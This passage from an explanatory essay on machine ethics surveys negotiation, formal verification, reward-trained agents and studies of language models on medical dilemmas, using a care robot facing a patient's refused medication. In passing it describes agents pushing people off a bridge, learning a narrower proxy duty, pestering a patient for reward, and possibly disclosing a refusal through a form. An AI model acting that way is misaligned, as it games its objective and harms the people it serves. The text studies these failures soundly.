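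In trials, pairs of real robots reached agreement in more than 73 per cent of scenarios, taking 0.67 seconds on average. An agreement means only that one user's stated values supported giving way, so the right person may not have got the lift.

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to a single robot with several users. In its example, the robot is taking Alice and her small child to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks for help to reach a pharmacy. The robot negotiates on behalf of both Alice and Bob.

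Each profile ranks considerations from 1 to 5, and the robot adds the ranks that apply. By Alice's ranking, Bob's age counts for 2, while her child and the urgency of her need count for 4 + 3 = 7, so she does not give way. By Bob's ranking, the child alone counts for 5 and his own age for 4, so the robot continues with Alice without having to count her urgency. If neither person would give way by their own ranking, the robot falls back on a rule such as first come, first served. In simulation, the robot responded within 1.5 seconds, and its response time grew almost in proportion to the amount of user input.

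This is a weighted sum in which the users set the weights, so it has the same weaknesses as any other weighted sum. By Alice's ranking, a person with a health condition counts for 5, but someone who is elderly, disabled and in a hurry counts for 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, however serious the health condition is. A selfish user could also rank his own circumstances highest and almost never give way. Reichert and colleagues limit false claims by verifying some emergencies, for example by scanning a boarding pass, but they cannot check in this way whether someone's stated values are sincere.

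In home care, negotiation could help decide which of two patients the nurse should visit first. It is less useful for the refused medication, because the conflict is between the woman's own health and her own wishes, so there is no second person to negotiate with.

### What formal verification can prove

Explicit rules also appeal to engineers, who can try to prove that a program follows them. Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth proving into those about whether the program correctly applies its ethical theory and those about whether it does the right thing in a specific scenario.

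For the first group, they tested a robot's ethical software using Isaac Asimov's laws as a stand-in for a serious code. The software received two or three possible tasks, with statements about which was better under each law. The model checker went through every combination of these statements and showed that the robot would choose a task that violated the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only if every other task violated the first or second. Dennis and colleagues report a similar proof for an autonomous vehicle. It carries out a plan that is unethical according to its own information only when it has no ethical plan, and then it picks the least unethical one.

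A proof that the robot notifies someone only when its principle permits does not establish that the robot's information and values are correct. If the doctor means to enter 20 hours as the time a missed dose takes to do its greatest harm, but types 2, the proof is still valid. The principle then requires the robot to notify the doctor after a tenth of the intended time.

The smart home that would not evacuate in the dark shows that a mistake in the values can be harder to see. In its model, turning on the lights lets people see, which lets them leave and reach safety. The program tests whether one thing causes another by changing the first and checking whether the second still happens. If the lights are off at night, nobody gets out, so the lights count as a cause of the rescue. Because the lights have a value of −1 for using electricity, the doctrine of double effect forbids them as a means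 to the rescue, even though the total value is still +9.

During the day, people can see without the lights, so this obstacle disappears. A team that tested the house only in daylight could have missed the fault. A proof that the program applied the doctrine correctly would not have revealed it either, because the program did apply the doctrine correctly.

Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that stakeholders can't guarantee a system's ethics by approving its values. Each entry in the model looks reasonable: safety is good, wasting electricity is slightly bad, and people need light to find the door. But they think many people, especially those without training in how such programs reason, would miss what follows from combining these entries with the doctrine. The designers also missed it, and at first could not agree on how to correct it.

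They now favour treating electricity use as a separate effect of having the lights on. The lights themselves would then have no negative value. Using electricity would still count as −1, but it would be a side effect, since it is the light that lets people escape. The verdict therefore depends on where someone puts the −1 in the diagram, even when the fire, the house and everyone's opinion of electricity stay the same.

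Proofs about specific scenarios can catch such faults. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house always evacuates people in a fire, day or night. The right answer in that requirement doesn't depend on the values in the model, so a wrong value can make the verification fail. This method works only for scenarios that somebody has thought of and for which people agree on the answer. For the care robot, a model checker could easily check "never notify anyone about a vitamin", but it could not check "notify only when she would want it on reflection" until somebody defined that condition.

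*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the related concern that HERA, the basis for the smart home's software, relies on causal models that a person has to build in advance and that the machine cannot revise when it meets new information or a new environment. The survey adds that validating a robot's ethics requires expensive and careful experiments, so researchers have tended to rely on standard dilemmas instead.

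One response is to give the program different values for different contexts. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) use model checking to verify that stakeholders' key values hold in every context. Each context-specific part of their ethical model is preceded by a logical condition that controls when it applies. Designers could use this to switch off the penalty for electricity during a fire, or to make the care robot treat a refusal differently when the woman has a fever. They would still need to anticipate the fever and give the robot a thermometer.

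## Relying on a trained model for ethical judgement

Designers who cannot anticipate every situation might instead train a robot on many examples and hope that it copes with situations they never described. Most of the capable AI systems of 2026 get their behaviour from training rather than from a programmed table of duties. It is less clear whether training produces a system that treats a person's refusal as a reason to act differently, or only an optimiser whose rewards usually favour decent behaviour.

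### Adding ethics to a system that learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, which gives an action for every situation, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is

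r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

where γ is a number from 0 to 1. A robot that earned a point for every tablet the woman swallowed would learn to pester her if pestering worked.

One way to discourage this is to add ethical terms to the reward. Let R₀ be the reward for the task, R_N a penalty for breaking norms and R_E a bonus for praiseworthy acts. The agent then maximises

R₀ + w · (R_N + R_E)

This is a weighted sum, so the best policy depends on w. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues devised a method for calculating the smallest w at which the best policy for the whole sum is also best for its ethical part.

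The other way is to leave the task reward unchanged and add a separate module that works out what is obligatory and restricts the learner to optimising among permitted actions. Emery Neufeld's "normative supervisor", for example, uses a logic of obligations to block actions that break its rules.

### Reasons as defaults

Lisa Dargasz builds a more flexible module of this kind in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The robot could knock people into the river, and people sometimes fall in by themselves and need rescuing.

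The module follows the philosopher John Horty, who models reasons as defaults, meaning rules that hold unless something defeats them. Each default links a fact to an obligation:

- someone is on the bridge → do not push anyone in
- someone is in the water → rescue them

Some defaults have priority over others. A default binds the robot if the fact that triggers it is present, its obligation does not conflict with one the robot has already accepted, and no applicable higher-ranked default requires something incompatible. For example, if someone is drowning while someone else blocks the bridge, and rescuing ranks higher, only the duty to rescue binds. If neither default ranks higher, the robot picks one at random so that it can still act.

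Reasons of this kind do not add up like terms in a weighted sum. If the robot has a high-ranked default to keep a refusal private, five lower-ranked reasons for calling the nurse cannot together outweigh it. A designer who thinks they should outweigh it must add a default for the combination. Horty also describes a version in which reasons can change the priorities, which might suit a refusal that excludes other reasons from the decision. Dargasz uses the simpler version with fixed priorities.

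The robot starts with no defaults and learns them from a "moral judge", which can be a person, a group or, as in the experiments, a program. When the judge thinks the robot has violated an obligation, it names the obligation and the fact that gives rise to it. The robot adds the default linking the two if it is new, and ranks it above every default it was acting on at the time.

The module enforces prohibitions and positive duties differently. For a prohibition, it filters out actions that seem too likely to violate the prohibition, and the robot takes the most useful action left. For a duty such as rescue, a separately trained neural network takes control until the robot has fulfilled it. Anyone can therefore read which duties the robot is acting on, but its skill in fulfilling them comes from ordinary reward training.

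### Teaching the robot about the refused medication

Suppose the care robot has such a module, and the woman and her doctor act as its judge. It begins with two unranked defaults. One is to notify the nurse if a missed dose is dangerous, and the other is to tell nobody if the woman refuses a dose. On Monday she refuses her heart tablet, fully aware of the risk. The robot happens to pick the default about danger and notifies the nurse. The woman and her doctor object that she had refused, so the robot ranks the default about refusal above the one about danger.

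On Tuesday she refuses because she wrongly believes that she took the tablet at lunch, and the robot tells nobody. If the judges answer only that the missed dose was dangerous, the robot has to rank danger above refusal as well as below it, and its priorities become circular. They need to give a more specific reason, namely that she was mistaken. The robot's order is then

mistaken about the dose → notify
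refused → tell nobody
dangerous to miss → notify

with the highest priority at the top. On Wednesday she makes the same mistake about a vitamin, and the robot bothers the nurse for nothing. One more correction puts "harmless to miss → tell nobody" above the rest. After three corrections the robot handles all three evenings as the judges want, and it can give her a reason each time.

But the judge can only name facts that the robot already detects, because in Dargasz's definition the reason must be one of the labels the robot receives for its present situation. If no label exists for "the tablets make her dizzy", nobody can teach the robot that dizziness matters. The robot therefore needs a complete list of facts, much as the Andersons' robots needed a complete list of duties.

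### Reasons and rewards in the same simulation

Dargasz tested the module in a simulated seven-by-seven grid, with a judge that ranked rescuing people above not pushing them. The agent delivered its package in all 1,000 runs. Someone ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the agent rescued people every time. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, as often as it detected a conflict between its two duties.

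For comparison, she trained an agent with Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' weighted reward. This agent also delivered every package, rescued people in all 874 runs in which someone fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the swimmer in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and went there to wait. The agent with explicit reasons often finished its delivery before anyone fell, so it carried out fewer rescues.

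The plain optimiser behaved better here. The 44 people went into the river because the module equates the duty to rescue with the next move of the rescue network. That network always hurries, so the module counts even a harmless pause as a violation. Dargasz points out that the judge did not know how long a swimmer could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push someone in. Hurrying is easier to defend without that knowledge.

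The ranking also stayed the same when the odds changed. In one test, every run began with the two duties in conflict, and a collision had a 50 per cent chance of pushing the person off. When a swimmer had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed 456 people off in 1,000 runs and reached the swimmer in time in 761. At 30 per cent, it pushed 450 off and reached the swimmer in time in only 413. A care robot built this way would treat a remote danger like a near-certain one, unless someone set a threshold for the label "dangerous".

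Both agents did badly when Dargasz changed their surroundings after training.

| Change after training | Agent with explicit reasons | Agent with weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| People fall in at a different place | Rescues in 99 of 396 runs | Rescues in 61 of 791 runs |
| The person blocking one bridge now blocks the other | 438 pushes in 1,000 runs | 195 pushes in 1,000 runs |

The agent with explicit reasons never lost its rule against pushing people. But its collision network had learned to predict collisions on the left bridge, so it did not flag one when the agent walked into someone on the right bridge. The module did make repairs easier. To deal with the new drowning spot, Dargasz only had to retrain the rescue network, whereas the other agent needed a new weight and complete retraining.

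The robot can also learn a different duty from the one its judge intended. It was supposed to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the network learned only to avoid pushing, because it lost points only for pushing. A care robot trained to "tell nobody" could similarly learn not to message the nurse but still display missed doses on a screen in the hall.

### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

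Dargasz's tests used a few small worlds and one pair of duties. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 environments based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes in a way that harms others. It describes each norm by the behaviour or outcome it concerns, a measure of how much a policy exhibits that behaviour or outcome, the norm's rank, and whether it requires or forbids the behaviour or outcome. A policy scores from 0 to 1 on each norm, where 1 means full compliance.

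The overall score is a weighted average. The lowest of k norms has a weight of 1, and each higher weight follows from those below it:

wᵢ₋₁ = (wᵢ + … + wₖ + 1) / β

Here β is the smallest difference in compliance that counts. If β is 0.01, two norms get weights of 200 and 1, so even a slight improvement on the higher norm outweighs any improvement on the lower one.

In one scenario, the trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley so that it kills three others, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. The formula gives these scores:

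| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

If avoiding personal harm ranks first, letting two more people die lowers the score by only 0.002. The score can therefore be close to 1 even when the result on a lower-ranked norm is terrible.

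Rosen and colleagues tested five agents. One acted at random, one used a standard learning algorithm, PPO, with rewards only for its task, and one used PPO with a penalty for violating norms. The other two used "safe" learning algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which are designed to keep violations below a limit. PPO with penalties came first in all 14 combinations of scenario and ranking in the published table, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996, while CPO scored from 0.470 to 0.906. The agent rewarded only for its task usually behaved worse than the random agent, scoring below it in 12 of the 14.

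Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe-learning methods often fail in such dilemmas and that ethical decision-making needs more principled approaches. The best-performing method simply added norm penalties to its task reward, which could instead suggest that optimisation is enough. But its penalties came from the same ranked norms as the test, and the environment automatically signalled every violation. The experiment therefore shows that an optimiser can learn norms that people have already identified, ranked and made detectable. The woman's flat has no such signal for disrespect. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent norms of equal force, and some people would say that her health and her right to refuse have equal force.

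### Putting care dilemmas to language models

Large language models do not need labels prepared in advance. They learn to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and developers then train them further with feedback and written guidance. If the woman says that her tablets make her dizzy, a language model can take this into account even if nobody has listed dizziness as a relevant fact. It may still give the reason too much or too little weight, and researchers have begun to compare models' answers with those of clinicians.

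For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025), Mugu, Carr and colleagues wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, including seven about refused treatment. In one of the seven, a fully oriented 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses help from an ambulance crew. They gave the cases to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced, and compared the models' answers with the majority view of five physicians.

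| Model | Agreement at first | Agreement after changes to the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 39 of 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 38 of 44 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

At first Gemini did no better than tossing a coin. The models agreed with one another far more than with the physicians, which suggests a shared bias rather than random error. The later figures look much better, but Mugu and colleagues revised the prompts on the same 44 cases until they could not reduce the disagreements any further. They did not test the final prompts on new cases.

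One of the revised questions concerns a nine-year-old girl whose teacher brings her to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. The original question asked whether the surgeon could proceed, and Gemini answered yes because the operation was in the girl's interest. The revised question asked whether the surgeon had the necessary consent and authority, and Gemini answered no because her parents had to consent. The revision pointed out a consideration that the models had missed and that an ethical reasoner should have noticed by itself, and a robot alone with a patient would have nobody to reword the question for it.

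Newer models are much more consistent, but consistency can also be a problem. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, presented 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 physicians and 12 models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable recommendations that served different values. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model, asked about each dilemma ten times, gave the same answer at least nine times in 82 per cent of cases. It was no less consistent where the physicians were most divided.

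A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another doctor. If one model runs the robots in 1,000 homes, its priorities reach all of them, and Chandak and colleagues estimated what those priorities were. For each case they recorded whether an option promoted a value (+1), violated it (−1) or did neither (0). They then fitted

log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ w(v) · Δ(v)

where Δ(v) is the difference between the two options on value v, and the sum covers autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. When they converted the weights to shares, autonomy received 43.7 per cent for the physicians as a group. Eight of the 12 models were within the range of variation among individual physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent. A robot built on one of them might override the woman's refusal more readily than most of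 these physicians would.

The exact shares depend heavily on who decides which values an option serves. When other physicians repeated that step, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, although the models' ranking by distance from the physicians changed little. The physicians were also a convenience sample from the United States. The weighted sum summarises the models' choices, but does not show that either the models or doctors calculate such a sum when choosing.

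The models' answers did not depend much on exact wording. In tests of three models, rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9 per cent of the answers, compared with 3 per cent when the researchers repeated the same question. Reversing the meaning of those sentences changed 23 per cent. Chandak and colleagues take this as evidence that the models respond to values rather than phrasing. It is some evidence, but most answers stayed the same even after the reversal. Other facts in a case may have settled the answer, or the models may have given those values too little weight.

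A model's judgement also seems to depend on who is making the decision. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that models favour autonomy when the prompt presents the choice as the patient's, the patient's welfare when a clinician decides, and fairness when a committee does. Some of this is reasonable, because a committee has other patients to consider. But the woman has the same right to refuse a tablet whether the robot's instructions call it her assistant or the nurse's. A manufacturer could change how much weight the robot gives her refusal by rewriting one line of those instructions, perhaps without noticing the effect.

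Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models about 60 very short dilemmas, three times each. On average, two models agreed on 79 per cent of cases. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, endorsed the proposed action in only 16.7 per cent of its answers, compared with 38.9 to 44.4 per cent for the others, yet it never changed an answer between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the highest median confidence, 0.95, but its answers were less stable than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported 0.75. A care service therefore cannot take a model's stability or reported confidence as a sign of good judgement. The researchers did not define correct answers, so their figures do not show which model was right.

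### Whether the stated reasons drive the choice

A language model can also explain its recommendation, which a network trained only on rewards cannot do. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), which tested models on a set of medical-ethics questions, found that most answered clinical dilemmas with correct information but did not point out the conflict between principles. By contrast, Chandak and colleagues' models averaged 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 for mentioning the values on each side before choosing. These models were newer, but their task was also easier, since two opposed recommendations make the conflict hard to miss.

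A robot may cite a value in its explanation without having acted on it. Suppose a robot calls a nurse after a woman misses a dose of medicine, and says it called because she sounded confused. One can test this explanation by repeating the situation with a woman who sounds clear-headed. If the robot no longer calls, the confusion probably made the difference. If it still calls, the explanation may be false, or the danger of the missed dose may have been enough reason to call. A second test, in which a clear-headed woman misses a vitamin she can safely skip, would help to separate these possibilities.

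*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) uses a similar design. It combines two clinical cases with 13 conditions that vary what the patient values, and runs each combination once. Testing a care robot would require many more cases and repetitions, because a single changed answer could be due to chance.

Even if a model's answers always changed as they should, there would be some doubt about its explanations. The model might respond to a word such as "muddled" in the description of a woman, and then produce a sentence about her capacity to decide. It would pass the tests until one described a woman who joked that she was muddled and then explained her reasons clearly. Tests should therefore change the words while keeping the facts the same, and also change the facts while keeping most of the words.

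### Answering a question and doing a job

These studies give a model a written case and ask for a recommendation. Whoever wrote the case has already noticed the dilemma, gathered the relevant facts and left out most others. A robot in the woman's flat has to do that itself while it charges its battery, answers the door and tries to get her to take her medicine on time.

Chandak and colleagues deliberately wrote cases with no obvious third option and little chance to postpone the decision. This makes the answers easy to compare, but it rules out gathering information, consulting someone and negotiating. In the refused medication case, the best choice may be to ask the patient why she refused and return in an hour. A model that matched the physicians on all 50 dilemmas could still ask her in a way that frightens her.

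A model's actions can also conflict with its stated principles. Chandak and colleagues cite several studies that found gaps between language models' stated values and their choices, and note that physicians show a similar gap. Suppose a model correctly answers that a robot should keep an informed refusal private. The care service then instructs it to keep the medication record complete, and the form has a box for the reason for a refusal. The model might fill in the box and send the form to the nurse without treating this as a disclosure. The model would also have to stay within its permissions, and written dilemmas do not test whether it would.

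The agents in MoralityGym did have to act, and the task-only agent shows how badly an agent can behave when only the task counts. But that agent was never given any information about norms, so its behaviour does not show that a language model would stop applying norms it had learned. A more relevant test would put a model in charge of a simulated flat for several weeks, with a patient who talks, a medication target and a way to send messages. The researchers would score the messages and visits, and ignore what the model said about ethics beforehand.

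### Principles as statements

Some critics think no amount of such testing would make up for the way these systems learn. In their part of Nallur and colleagues' paper, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu object that ethical principles are declarative, and that statistical learning alone cannot capture them. A declarative principle is a statement with logical consequences. For example, "No one may hide medicine in a competent patient's food" applies to every patient, medicine and meal, including ones nobody has imagined. A system that has learned from thousands of meals has only found a pattern that fits those meals and may not fit the next.

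The objection is to systems whose training produces only numerical settings. It does not apply to the Andersons' programs, which learned an explicit principle from examples, or to Dargasz's agent, which learns statements in the form of defaults.

Her agent with weighted rewards fits the objection well. It had learned to rescue people at only one spot, which looked like a general ability until people fell in elsewhere and it failed to rescue them. The rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them" covers every spot, but the agent that had this rule rescued people in only a quarter of the runs after the same change, because the network that carried out the rule had learned from the same narrow experience. A declarative principle therefore gives a robot the right aim in a new situation, but the robot can still fail if it has learned statistically how to achieve that aim.

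Language models are a harder case for Bringsjord and Govindarajulu. These models learn partly from declarative principles, because their training text includes codes of conduct, court judgments and philosophy. Developers also write principles for them. Chandak and colleagues note that Anthropic, in the constitution it wrote for its models, tells them to weigh people's autonomy and their protection from harm, among other values. A model that can state a principle, apply it to a new case and explain an exception has captured at least part of that principle.

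But a program that deduced its answer from a principle would give the same answer however someone phrased the facts. The language models changed up to 9 per cent of their answers. At least some of that is ordinary variation, and people are also sensitive to wording. Such variation matters a great deal for a ban on hiding medicine, because one violation is serious and the robot serves meals every day. It hardly matters when the robot is deciding how gently to ask about a refusal.

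The objection is therefore more convincing about guarantees than about competence. Designers could respond by dividing the work, much as Dennis and Fisher's arbiter does. A language model would interpret what the woman says, for example that she is refusing because she feels dizzy, and a short program would enforce the ban whatever the model concluded. Engineers could verify the program, but not the model's interpretation of her words.

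### What a behavioural test could settle

Behavioural tests can refute a claim about a model. If a manufacturer says that its robot never reveals an informed refusal, one message telling the nurse about such a refusal proves it wrong. Tests can also give an upper limit for the robot's failure rate. If it makes no mistakes in n independent trials, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n. After 300 trials without a mistake, that limit is 1 per cent, so a service that handles 150 refusals a day could still make one or two mistakes daily. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a mistake.

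This calculation assumes that the trials resemble the evenings the robot will face. Dargasz's agents had nearly perfect records until she moved the drowning spot. A test can include fevers, dizziness, jokes and anniversaries only if its writers think of them, and the difficulty of anticipating such cases is what led designers to use training. A careful service would keep testing after the robot is delivered, using real refusals that patients had agreed to share.

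Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model reasons ethically in the sense used here. Slavkovik's point about needing access to the programming applies especially to a trained network, whose programming is billions of numbers. Researchers would have to find something inside the model that represents "she understands the risk and refuses", alter it, and check whether the choice changes while the rest of the case stays the same. Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether models have internal representations of medical values that influence their decisions.
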